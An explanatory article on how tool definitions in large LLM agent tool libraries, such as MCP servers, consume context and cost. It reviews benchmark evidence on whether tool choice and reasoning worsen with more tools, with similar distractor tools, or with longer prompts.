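# Large tool libraries in LLM agents: how tool definitions fill the context, and what loading only the relevant ones does for tool choice and reasoning

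## What is a tool definition, and how does a large library fill an agent's context?

A large language model (LLM) produces text and cannot by itself look up a price, send an email or query a database. Developers add these abilities by connecting it to tools, which are functions in ordinary software that the model can request by writing a call in a fixed format. An LLM agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, with each call's result included in the input for its next output. A coding agent may have tools for reading files and running tests, while an office assistant may have tools for mail, calendars and chat.

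For each tool, the model needs a tool definition (also called a tool schema), which gives the tool's name, a description of what it does, and its parameters and their types. The definitions go into the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output, including its instructions and the conversation so far. Engineers measure context in tokens, fragments of text that average roughly four characters. An agent's tool library is all the tools it could use, whether or not the model sees their definitions. The simplest way to run an agent is full-library prompting, which puts every definition in the context on every request. Five definitions take up very little space, but several hundred can take up more than the task itself.

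### The parts of a definition

Developers usually write definitions in JSON, a common text format for structured data. This one, for an invented weather tool, follows the format of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models:

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Return tomorrow's weather for one city. Do not use it for past dates.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
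    "properties": {
      "city": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country, such as Lima, Peru"
      },
      "units": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

- **Name:** `get_forecast` is the identifier that the model has to write in order to call the tool.
- **Description:** the free text after it explains what the tool does and when to use it.
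- **Parameters:** these sit under `input_schema`. The tool takes a `city`, which the model must supply, and `units`, which it may leave out and which allows only two values.

Without line breaks and indentation, the definition is about 320 characters long, or about 80 tokens. Definitions in real products are often ten times as long. A schema can rule out a malformed value, but as Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* points out, it cannot express conventions, such as which date format a service expects or when to fill in an optional field. Developers therefore add longer descriptions and sample calls, which help the model use each tool correctly but take up much more of the context when there are hundreds of tools.

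### The tool-call loop

The model never runs a tool. In the division of labor that Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out, the model writes a structured request and other software carries it out. Suppose a user in Lima asks whether to take an umbrella tomorrow:

1. The application sends the model a request that contains the tool definitions and the user's question.
2. The model writes a call, which consists of the name `get_forecast` and the argument `"city": "Lima, Peru"`, and stops.
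3. The application reads the call and runs the function, which fetches the forecast from a weather service.
4. The application sends a second request, with the definitions again, the question, the model's call and the forecast.
5. The model answers the user or writes another call. In the second case the loop returns to step 3.

For a few tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs steps 3 and 4 on its own machines, but the order is the same.

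The definitions appear again in step 4 because the model has no memory of earlier requests. It computes each output from the tokens in the current request, so it can't see a definition that the second request leaves out. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists the tool definition among the things an application sends back with the result, and the sample code in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* passes the same list of tools both times. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the prompt. They count against the model's context limit, and OpenAI bills them as input. Anthropic also charges for names, descriptions and schemas. When a request includes at least one tool, Anthropic adds its own instructions, which take up 286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5.

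A long task multiplies all this. If the definitions take *D* tokens, each round of call and result adds *h* tokens, and the task needs *N* requests, then the model reads about

*N·D* + *h·N*(*N* − 1)/2

tokens, leaving aside the question and the other instructions. The second term is the growth that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, describe in their survey of agent costs, where the output of each step becomes an input cost of the next. With 55,000 tokens of definitions, 1,000 tokens per round and 20 requests, the definitions account for 1.1 million tokens and the accumulated history for 190,000. An agent that takes many small steps can thus spend most of its input on rereading descriptions of tools, most of which it never calls.

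### What a prompt cache saves

Model providers reduce this cost with a prompt cache. Before a model generates anything, it processes the prompt into an internal working state. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) calls this step the expensive part of handling input. The cache saves that state for the opening part of a prompt. When a later request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses the saved state and computes only what is new.

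Caching makes repeated text much cheaper to process. If writing to the cache costs *w* times the normal input price and reading from it costs *c* times, then *N* requests cost *w* + (*N* − 1)*c* times the price of processing the text once. With *w* = 1.25 and *c* = 0.1, ten requests cost 2.15 times that price, by the arithmetic in OpenAI's caching guide, against 10 times without a cache. Reads are even cheaper on some newer models. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a read multiplier of 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.2. At Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, the definitions in the 20-request task above would cost $4.40 without a cache and about $0.48 with one.

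That figure assumes that the definitions never change and that no cached entry expires. By default, an entry at Anthropic lasts five minutes from its last use, so an agent that waits longer than that for a slow tool pays the write price again. Changing the definitions also voids the cache. Anthropic's prompts put them first, ahead of the system instructions and the conversation, and a change at one level voids the cache for that level and everything after it. According to the table in Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, rewording a single tool description voids the whole cache. Listing the same tools in a different order has the same effect. An application that swaps definitions in and out of the front of the prompt between steps may therefore cost more to run even if it sends fewer tokens. Anthropic now has a beta feature that avoids this by letting developers add a definition as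 a new message partway through a conversation, which leaves the start of the prompt unchanged.

Tool definitions that total 55,000 tokens take up the same amount of context whether or not they are cached. A cache stores key-value states, the intermediate results that let a model refer back to earlier tokens, and the model still uses those states as it writes. Any influence the definitions have on the model's choices should also remain, because the prompt is the same.

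### How libraries grew

The earliest well-known work taught models about tools through training, with no definitions in the prompt. In *Toolformer*, from February 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a model to insert calls to a handful of tools, including a calculator and a search engine, into its own text. That June, OpenAI introduced function calling, which let developers send JSON schemas with a request and get back a call for their own code to run (Willison, 2023). One of the models released that day had a context of 16,000 tokens, which was large for the time. A month later, Yujia Qin and colleagues published *ToolLLM*, which collected about 16,000 real web APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services. No prompt could hold that many definitions, so they trained a retriever, a separate model that picks out the few APIs relevant to a request.

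Outside research, the builders of an agent could still choose its tools themselves. *Tool-space Interference*, by Easterbrook and Payne, describes this older arrangement using the example of Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinating agent hands work to four specialists. When the coordinator picked the wrong specialist, the developers could add an example to its prompt or rewrite the specialist's tools, because they controlled every part.

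The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024, lets users add tools to an agent themselves. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools to any compatible agent. The agent's software sends the server a `tools/list` request, receives the tool definitions, and passes them to the model. When the model writes a call, the software forwards it to the server as a `tools/call` request. Nobody has to write code for each pairing of agent and service, so a user can attach a server to an agent that is already in use. If the agent's software uses full-library prompting, it then loads the definition of every tool on that server, including tools the user will never need.

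Libraries assembled this way combine tools from developers who never consulted one another. According to the specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), tool names are unique only within a server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The agent's software then has to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. Under the specification, servers should also list their tools in a fixed order, partly to protect the prompt cache. The specification can do little about different names that mean nearly the same thing. In a study of 1,470 MCP servers, Easterbrook and Payne point to sets such as "search", "web_search", "bing_search" and "google_search" as a likely source of confusion for agents.

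MCP adoption has been fast. Anthropic put downloads of MCP's development kits at over 700 million a month in November 2026, up from about 90 million a year earlier, and more than 10,000 MCP connectors now exist for Claude (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*). *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools had reached 98 times their January level by August. These figures measure use of the protocol and are only weak evidence of how many tools a typical agent has. Tina Schuchman of Microsoft gave more direct evidence in the Model Context Protocol's July release announcement (2026), writing that MCP lets the company's agent platform go from dozens of integrations to thousands.

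### Counting the tokens

The best-known count of the tokens in such a library comes from Anthropic, which added up the tool definitions from five MCP servers that a software team might connect. The last column below shows the average tokens per tool, calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts.

| Server | What it serves | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | code hosting | 35 | ~26,000 | ~740 |
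| Slack | workplace chat | 11 | ~21,000 | ~1,900 |
| Sentry | error tracking | 5 | ~3,000 | ~600 |
| Grafana | monitoring dashboards | 5 | ~3,000 | ~600 |
| Splunk | log search | 2 | ~2,000 | ~1,000 |
| **Total** | | **58** | **~55,000** | **~950** |

All 55,000 tokens are in the context before the user types anything. Adding Jira, a project tracker, brings in about 17,000 more. The most that Anthropic reports from its own work is 134,000 tokens of definitions, before it reduced them. Its post uses a context of 200,000 tokens. The five servers would fill more than a quarter of that, and the 134,000 tokens would fill two thirds. In a context of a million tokens, the 134,000 would fill only 13 percent, but the model would still have to process all of them.

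Anthropic published these numbers, apparently in late 2025, to introduce a feature that loads definitions on demand, so it had no reason to pick servers with small definitions. Other measurements are lower. In *The MCP tax*, Sumi (2026) connected to popular servers in August 2026 and estimated the size of their definitions by assuming four characters per token. The definitions for Notion, a project-notes service, took about 19,000 tokens for 24 tools. Playwright, which controls a web browser, also has 24 tools, but its definitions took about 4,600 tokens. Those for Puppeteer, another browser tool, took about 600 tokens for seven tools.

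For GitHub, Sumi found 26 tools and roughly 4,000 tokens. That is about 150 tokens per tool, a fifth of Anthropic's per-tool figure. A rough conversion from characters to tokens hardly explains such a large gap, and the two probably measured different versions of the server. Neither source gives a reliable average, because Sumi's figure is a small site's one-time estimate and Anthropic's is a vendor's illustration. But both show that the number of tools is a poor guide to the number of tokens, which depends on the length of the descriptions and schemas. In Anthropic's count, Slack's 11 tools use nearly as many tokens as GitHub's 35.

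Tool results also fill the context, and Easterbrook and Payne found single results of more than 128,000 tokens. But results arrive only after the model has chosen a tool, and they need different remedies, such as shortening them before the model reads them.

### Three separate harms

People who complain of too many tools may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The first is that tool definitions cost money, add waiting time and take up context that the task could have used. Nobody disputes this, since it follows from token counts and price lists. A prompt cache removes much of the expense and the delay.

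The second is tool-selection errors. An agent makes one when it calls the wrong tool, calls an unnecessary tool, or fails to call a necessary one. Anthropic reports that agents fail most often by picking the wrong tool or filling in its parameters incorrectly, particularly when two names are as close as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. It gives no failure counts, and its example is about similar names, which could confuse a model even in a library of ten tools. Only controlled tests can settle whether errors rise with the number of tools alone.

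The third harm is worse reasoning on the task itself. A model might call the right tools, or need none, and still do worse at the mathematics or code because thousands of tokens of unrelated definitions precede the problem. To detect this, an experimenter has to keep the task the same, add definitions it doesn't need, and score the answer as well as the tool calls.

Published claims often don't separate wrong tool calls from poorer reasoning. Easterbrook and Payne define tool-space interference as a drop in end-to-end performance after someone adds an otherwise reasonable tool or agent, and such a drop could come from either problem or both. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because clearer tool names may prevent wrong calls but do nothing for an overfull context. Showing the model fewer definitions frees context immediately, but if the needed one is left out, the agent fails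 at a task it could have done with the full library.

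## Does tool choice get worse as more tools are shown?

Tool choice usually gets worse as more tools are shown, but how much worse varies widely. In *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025), several models fell from over 90 percent correct calls to under 25 percent as the list grew from about 50 tools to about 740. With newer models, *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 500 unrelated tools made almost no difference on average, while 1,500 lowered scores by 4 to 10 points. Other tests found hardly any change.

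Most of the tests below keep the needed tool visible and add distractors, which are tools the task doesn't need. A comparison with a retrieved shortlist isolates the effect of tool count less well, because the retriever may drop the needed tool or keep the tools most easily confused with it.

### From 49 tools to 741

Kate and colleagues at IBM Research took 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether a model can turn a request into the right call. They pooled the benchmark's tools and added random ones to each request until the definitions reached a set length. The shortest lists had 49 tools on average and took up 8,192 tokens. Longer ones had 102, 207, 417 and 741 tools, and the longest filled 120,000 tokens. The researchers also put the needed tool at five positions, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way down the list. A call counted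 as correct only if both the function name and the arguments matched the expected answer.

The table gives scores in percent on the benchmark's "simple" subset, where each request has one correct function. In the first two score columns, the needed tool stays a tenth of the way down the list, so only the list's length changes. The last column shows how much the score varies with the needed tool's position in the longest list.

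| Model | Best score | Worst score | Range with about 741 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 83 | 74–83 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 45 | 14–45 |
| ToolACE-8B | 92 | 28 | 28–71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 22 | 19–32 |
| BitAgent-8B | 92 | 12 | 12–57 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 81 | 9 | 8–18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 9 | 9–17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92 | 2 | 2–40 |

GPT-4o lost 11 points, and every other model in the table lost at least 46. The clear drops came at the two longest settings, with 417 and 741 tools. For some models, the position of the needed tool in the list also mattered a great deal. ToolACE-8B, a small model trained for tool calling, scored anywhere from 28 to 71 percent with the same number of tools, and tended to do better when the needed tool came late in the list.

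GPT-4o also produced the one exception to the downward trend. On another subset, "live_simple", it scored between 65 and 81 percent with 741 tools, but its lowest score, 60 percent, came with a shorter list. To save money, Kate and colleagues ran GPT-4o at only three lengths and three positions, so its curve is rougher than the others.

Mistral Large fell furthest, from 94 percent to zero. At the longest setting, it often stopped writing tool calls. When asked for the area of a triangle, for example, it worked out the answer in prose. In another case it wrote `prime_factors` when the tool was named `get_prime_factors`. The logged prompts exceeded 127,000 tokens, close to the model's context limit, so it may have failed because of the prompts' length, regardless of their content. The paper's abstract excludes Mistral Large when it gives the performance drop as 7 to 85 percent. Those percentages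 don't match the drops calculated from the published best and worst scores, which are safer to use.

Some of the measured loss has little to do with choosing between tools. The common errors were malformed calls, calls to the wrong function, and calls to the right function with wrong arguments. The weaker models made more malformed calls. The pool also contains near-duplicates. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), who pooled BFCL's simple functions in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, give `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area` as an example. A longer random list is more likely to include a near-duplicate of the correct function, and a model that calls the near-duplicate gets no credit even if that call would have worked.

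### Where accuracy stayed level

Sengupta, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ToolDreamer*, found no comparable fall at smaller sizes. Their paper is about a tool retriever, but in an appendix they tested two models without one. They took requests from Seal-Tools, a dataset for training models to call tools, and added random tools to the ones each request needed until the list had between 10 and 128. They then shuffled the list. An answer counted as correct only if it made the right call with appropriate arguments, which is about as strict as the scoring in LongFuncEval.

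Both models' performance stayed roughly level up to the largest number of tools the test could show them. For Qwen3 that was about 50, after which the prompt no longer fit in its 32,000-token context. GPT-4.1 has a million-token context and could have read many more definitions, but its test stopped at 128 tools because OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service accepted no more in a single request.

This result deserves some weight because a steep fall would have helped the researchers promote their retriever. Instead, they base their case for retrieval on the hard limits on context and requests. But they published the curves only as a graph, without the underlying scores or the number of requests, so readers could easily miss a decline of a few points. The distractors were also random, and a random tool is often easy to rule out.

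*ToolDreamer* and LongFuncEval also conflict less than they seem to, because their tests overlap only between about 50 and 128 tools. LongFuncEval's clear deterioration begins well above that range, where *ToolDreamer* has no data. Together, the results suggest that a capable model can handle about a hundred random tools.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ToolMATH*, also found little change with newer models. They turned the steps of worked mathematics solutions into tools, gave each problem the tools it needed, and then added tools from other problems. With five added tools from the same branch of mathematics, Claude 4.6 fell from 98.4 to 97.8 percent correct and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 99.2 to 99.0, while GPT-5 stayed at 99.2.

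These scores measure final answers, though, and the strongest models could solve most of the math problems without tools. GPT-5 called a tool in only about 5 percent of the problems. Adding the distractors raised the share of problems in which Gemini called a tool from 5.4 to 18.9 percent, but its accuracy barely changed.

GPT-4o-mini's results are more informative because it called tools in 86 percent of problems. Its accuracy fell from 57.9 to 55.3 percent with five distractors. Accuracy did not decline steadily between 5 and 50 distractors, even when Choi and colleagues chose distractors that resembled the needed tools. For example, on problems with four dependent steps and the most similar distractors, the model scored 78 percent with 5 distractors and 85 percent with 50.

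### Up to 1,500 unrelated tools

GatewayBench, the study with the most tools, tests MCP gateways, which are programs that sit between an agent and many MCP servers and control which tool definitions reach the agent. Four of the seven gateways pass on every definition, which amounts to full-library prompting. Zheng and colleagues ran 150 simulated tasks in customer management, finance and travel, first with only the tools belonging to the tasks and then with 500, 1,000 or 1,500 more.

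The extra tools came from a pool of 11,118 real definitions, but they had no working code behind them and returned an error when called. A plausible one would have caused failures that don't occur with a real server, so for each field of work, the researchers used an LLM to remove every server whose tools overlapped with it. The test therefore measures the effect of clearly irrelevant tools, which ought to be the easiest to ignore.

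The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the four gateways. OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw are the agent software that runs the loop around the model.

| Model and agent software | No extra tools | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 75.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 86.7 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 83.3 |

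Showing the models 500 tools has no measurable effect. GPT-5.1 starts to do worse at 1,000, and GPT-5.4 only at 1,500. When the same GPT-5.4 agent searched for its tools through the other three gateways, it completed 85.1 percent of tasks without extra tools and 85.6 percent with 1,500, so the tasks had not become harder.

Zheng and colleagues ran each combination only once. Each average in the table comes from 600 runs, 150 for each gateway. If the runs are independent, the standard error on GPT-5.4's 3.9-point fall is about 2 points, so the fall is likely real, but not certain. GPT-5.1's 10-point fall is nearly four times its standard error. Results for single gateways are much noisier. With Lunar, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3, 84.0, 89.3 and 78.0 percent as the list grew. With Agentgateway, it scored slightly higher with 1,500 extra tools than with none.

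The definitions were also short. GPT-5.4's prompts grew from about 8,300 to 233,300 tokens per turn, or roughly 150 tokens for each added tool. Definitions from the five servers in Anthropic's count averaged about 950 tokens each. At that length, about 240 tools would have filled the same amount of context, so 500 long definitions may not be harmless.

In a smaller test with real MCP servers and GPT-5.1, Zheng and colleagues again found no decline. Using Agentgateway, the agent completed 52.3 percent of tasks with 158 unrelated tools, 52.0 percent with 254 and 54.0 percent with 358. The series has no result for fewer than 158 unrelated tools, so the completion rate may have already fallen by that point.

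*MCP-Universe* (2025), the benchmark that supplied those tasks, gives some reason to suspect this, at least for older models. It compared agents connected only to the relevant servers with agents connected to seven servers and 94 tools. With the larger set, Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate on navigation tasks halved, from 22.2 to 11.1 percent. GPT-4.1's fell from 23.1 to 15.4 percent in browser automation and from 40 to 35 percent in financial analysis. But these examples were picked to illustrate a decline, and they rest on few tasks. The navigation percentages are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, which would mean Claude's successes fell from 10 to 5.

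### The thresholds in circulation

Vendors' advice is more definite than any of these experiments. According to *Tool search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its on-demand loading feature, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when more than 30 to 50 are available. The page gives no test, scores or specific model to support this. Its list of models that support the feature runs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, so it covers current models, but it applies one threshold to all of them. A single threshold is hard to reconcile with GatewayBench, where GPT-5.1 lost about two and a half times as many points as GPT-5.4.

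The figure could still be right for tools with long or similar definitions. The closest test of it above is in *MCP-Universe*, where Claude 4 Sonnet did worse with 94 tools than with only the relevant ones. But comparing two tool counts can't locate a threshold, and Claude 4 Sonnet is older than every model on Anthropic's list. The page also recommends tool search from 10 tools upward, or once the definitions exceed 10,000 tokens. At that size, this is presumably to reduce cost and save room in the context, since the page gives a higher tool count for the loss of accuracy.

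Easterbrook and Payne, at Microsoft, report that OpenAI's documentation recommended a lower limit, well below 20 tools. They cite no experiment to support this advice. Their survey found many MCP servers with more than 20 tools but did not measure how accuracy changes at that point. They describe work from the summer of 2025, so the advice predates the models in GatewayBench. The most direct evidence is Sengupta and colleagues' curve for GPT-4.1, which shows no visible drop as the number of tools passes 20, at least when the other tools are chosen at random.

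Easterbrook and Payne also mention OpenAI's limit of 128 tools per request, the same cap that ended the GPT-4.1 test. This limit restricts what a request may contain and is not evidence of how many tools a model can handle. It also no longer applies everywhere, since the GPT-5.4 prompts in GatewayBench contained all 1,500 extra definitions. Some agent products set their own caps. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the coding tools Cursor and Cline allowed at most 40 tools at once to keep the context from filling up, so these caps are little evidence about tool choice.

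### Why the results differ so much

Much of the spread comes from differences between models. In LongFuncEval, the best scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equal, but their worst scores were 61 points apart. The agent software also matters. In GatewayBench, GPT-5.1 lost 10 points under one kind of agent software and 6 under the other, with the same tasks and added tools.

Training a model on the particular tools can reverse the trend. *TimeART* (2026) tested models on questions about time series, such as spotting trends and anomalies, and increased the number of analysis tools from 5 to 21. Accuracy fell from 43.5 to 40.3 percent for Qwen3 8B without this training, but rose from 48.5 to 57.1 percent for a model trained to use the tools. The added tools were useful, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of distraction, but real libraries also grow by adding useful tools. Each extra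 tool gives the model another option to choose from but also lets it do more, and the net effect depends on how well the model can use the tool.

The choice of distractors probably matters at least as much as their number. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) added 2 to 10 tools that resembled the needed ones but were irrelevant to the task. In one setting, a model had to write a complete plan before acting. In the other, it saw a task already under way, including earlier tool results, and had to choose the next one to three actions. The table gives the percentage of responses that an LLM judge rated correct for three of the twelve models.

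| Model | Complete plan | With added tools | Next actions | With added tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 55.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 67.0 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2 | 69.9 | 80.0 | 82.9 |

Ten or fewer similar tools lowered GPT-5's score on complete plans by 22 points, while 1,500 unrelated tools lowered GPT-5.1's score in GatewayBench by at most 10. The tasks and scoring are too different for a strict comparison, but other results also suggest that similar tools make the choice harder. In *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026), which used 128 deliberately confusable tools, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 57.2 percent of the time when shown all of them and 61.9 percent when shown a selected 5. Even 5 tools can be too many when the extra ones are similar to the right one. In Repantis and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1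 percent of the time from lists of 5 and 93.1 percent from shorter lists that varied with the request.

In the planning results, the effect of added tools also depends on whether the test scores complete plans or next actions. With the same kind of added tools, Gemini 3 Pro got worse at complete plans and slightly better at next actions. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to accumulated errors, since a complete plan contains many choices and one bad choice can ruin it. If each choice keeps a fraction *r* of its former success rate, a plan with *n* independent choices keeps *r*ⁿ. GPT-5's scores fit this formula well. Its next-action score fell to 92 percent of its former level, and four such losses in a row would leave 72 percent, the same share that its plan score retained.

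However, accumulation can't explain Gemini's fall, because Gemini's next-action score went up. It also can't fully explain GPT-5's fall. GPT-5 lost 22 points, or about 165 of 750 plans, but used an added tool only 115 times. Some of those plans must have gone wrong without an added tool, unless the judge or ordinary variation between runs accounts for the difference.

Task success rates can also hide poor tool choices. An agent in GatewayBench that calls an irrelevant tool gets an error message and can try another, so its choices may get worse well before it starts to fail tasks. A separate score for tool choice would show this, but few of these experiments report one. *JTPRO* (2026) reports one for lists of 500 and 1,000 tools. The larger list mainly reduced how often models picked the right tool. When they did pick it, they still filled in its arguments well, unlike the weaker models in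 LongFuncEval, which often failed to write a valid call.

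## Is the harm caused by prompt length or by similar tools?

Similar tools seem to do most of the harm to tool choice. Adding just three definitions that resemble the right one lowers accuracy, while recent models can read tens of thousands of tokens of unrelated definitions with little or no loss of accuracy. Prompt length also has an effect on its own, but the clearest evidence comes from small or older models on tasks without tools. A tool's position in the list matters most when little else distinguishes it from similar tools.

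Tests that only add random tools to a list can't separate the two causes, because a longer list is also more likely to contain a near-duplicate of the needed tool. If one random tool in a thousand is a near-duplicate, a list with 50 distractors has a 5 percent chance of containing at least one. With 740 distractors, the chance is 52 percent.

### What each cause predicts

If prompt length alone causes the harm, 20,000 tokens of essays should reduce an agent's accuracy as much as 20,000 tokens of tool definitions.

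If position matters, moving the needed tool within the same list should change the results. The usual hypothesis is that models miss a tool in the middle of a long list more often than one at either end.

If the harm comes from tools that resemble the needed one, a near-duplicate should cause errors even in a list of two or three tools, and unrelated tools should do little harm, however many there are.

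### How attention could produce these effects

LLMs combine information from different parts of the context through a calculation called attention. For each token it processes, the model scores the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Suppose one useful token has a score of *s* and *n* useless ones have a score of 0. The useful token gets the weight

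*w* = *e*ˢ / (*e*ˢ + *n*)

With *s* = 10, that weight is 96 percent among 1,000 useless tokens but only 29 percent among 55,000. This dilution is one way length alone could hurt, but a slightly higher score makes up for much of it. With *s* = 12, the useful token keeps 75 percent of the weight among 55,000 others. A rival token with an equally high score is harder to overcome, because it gets an equal share of the weight and keeps *w* below one half even in a very short prompt.

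This is an illustration, and its link to tool choice is conjecture. A real model makes many such calculations in many layers, and the experiments below measure outputs without testing whether dilution caused them.

Position could matter because models also represent where tokens are relative to one another. If useful tokens are rarely tens of thousands of positions apart in training, a model may handle such distances badly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) favor an explanation of this kind, in which training produces a positional bias. Their experiments give it some support but don't test it directly.

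### Adding text without adding tools

Du and colleagues split short arithmetic, multiple-choice and programming problems into the facts and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They separately asked each model to copy the facts word for word, to check that it could still find them. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them still dropped by 24.2 percent.

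Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Llama and Mistral 7B, the two small models in the study, still lost at least 7 percent on every task at 30,000 tokens. The researchers then hid the filler from the attention calculation, so the models could attend only to the facts and the question, which remained 30,000 positions apart. Llama's accuracy fell from 97 to 47 percent at adding three numbers from a list of 50, and from 86.1 to 66.5 percent on grade-school math.

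The hidden tokens received no weight, so dilution can't explain those losses. Distance can't fully explain them either, because accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral when the blank space came first and the facts were right next to the question.

Larger models generally lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school math, 1 point on multiple-choice questions and nothing on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the math. A Claude model fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so the model probably failed to give a usable answer in many cases, which is a different problem from reasoning badly.

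Shortening the prompt recovered much of the loss. In one test, Mistral first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem in a new prompt with only those facts. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its score on grade-school math from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. An agent that sees only a shortlist of tools might benefit in the same way, but the test had no tools.

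All five models are also well behind current ones. GatewayBench is a better guide to tool use by recent models. In that benchmark, GPT-5.4's task completion did not drop when 500 unrelated tools added about 75,000 tokens to each prompt, so any effect of prompt length on its task completion must be small at this size.

### Position in the list

The idea that models neglect the middle of a prompt comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues. They found that the models of the time made better use of information at the beginning or end of a long prompt than of information in between.

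Tests with tools show no such regular pattern. In LongFuncEval, ToolACE-8B tended to do better when the needed tool came late in the list. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports a test of three models on 2,795 requests, with the correct tool either first or tenth in a list of ten. Which position gave better accuracy depended on the model. Moving the correct tool from first to tenth raised accuracy by 2 points for Jev and 4 points for Liquid d1, but lowered it by 13 points for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The test left out the middle positions, and a list of ten is probably too short to show the effect that Liu and colleagues described.

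Position has a much larger effect when the tools are interchangeable. In trials with two equivalent tools in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first one 80 to 97 percent of the time. Claude picked it only 21 percent of the time.

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models lists of two, three or five tools that could all do the job. When the tools differed only in their names, the models often picked the first one listed. But when the request was to copy someone in on an email and only one of two tools had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

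In short lists, then, position mainly affects which of several interchangeable tools the model picks. That effect is unlikely to explain all of ToolACE-8B's 43-point swing with the long lists in LongFuncEval.

### Adding a few similar tools

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested the effect of similar tools in lists so short that length could hardly matter. They took 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and had one LLM write related requests that needed different tools, and a second LLM write definitions for those tools. For a question about the most points scored in a single basketball game, for example, the new tools included one for career points. They removed any new tool whose definition was too close to the original tool's, since it might do the same job.

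The average list grew from 2.7 tools to 5.6. At LongFuncEval's average of about 170 tokens per definition, that adds only about 500 tokens. All nine models did worse, with relative drops from 1 percent for Qwen2.5 72B to 8 percent for Granite 3.1 8B. The smallest drops mean little, since Qwen2.5 72B got only two fewer of the 200 requests right, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every model.

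Calls to the wrong function made up 23 to 56 percent of the new failures, depending on the model. In other failures, the model chose the right function but gave it wrong arguments, or made two calls when the request needed one. Similar tools can therefore cause errors even when the model picks the right tool.

### Similar and random tools in equal numbers

The most direct comparison comes from an appendix to *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), a paper about training small models to call tools. Zhan, Liu and colleagues took 4,000 requests and filled each tool list up to a fixed size with distractors, always keeping the needed tools. The distractors were either random tools or the ones whose names and descriptions were closest in meaning to the needed tools. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B after standard reinforcement learning on tool calls.

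| Tools shown | Tokens, random | Success (%), random | Tokens, similar | Success (%), similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list (about 5) | 943 | 76.6 | 943 | 76.6 |
| 20 | 4,614 | 67.5 | 3,693 | 36.5 |
| 50 | 11,064 | 60.6 | 8,522 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 17,177 | 54.8 | 14,483 | 31.1 |

The lists of similar tools used fewer tokens than the lists of random tools at every size, so length can't explain why they did more harm. Twenty similar tools did more harm than 100 random ones, though they used about a fifth of the tokens. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

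As similar tools were added, success fell by 40 points by the time the list reached 20 tools, and by only 5 more as it grew to 100. Competition among similar tools would produce this pattern, because Zhan and colleagues added the tools most like the correct one first, so each later tool was easier to rule out.

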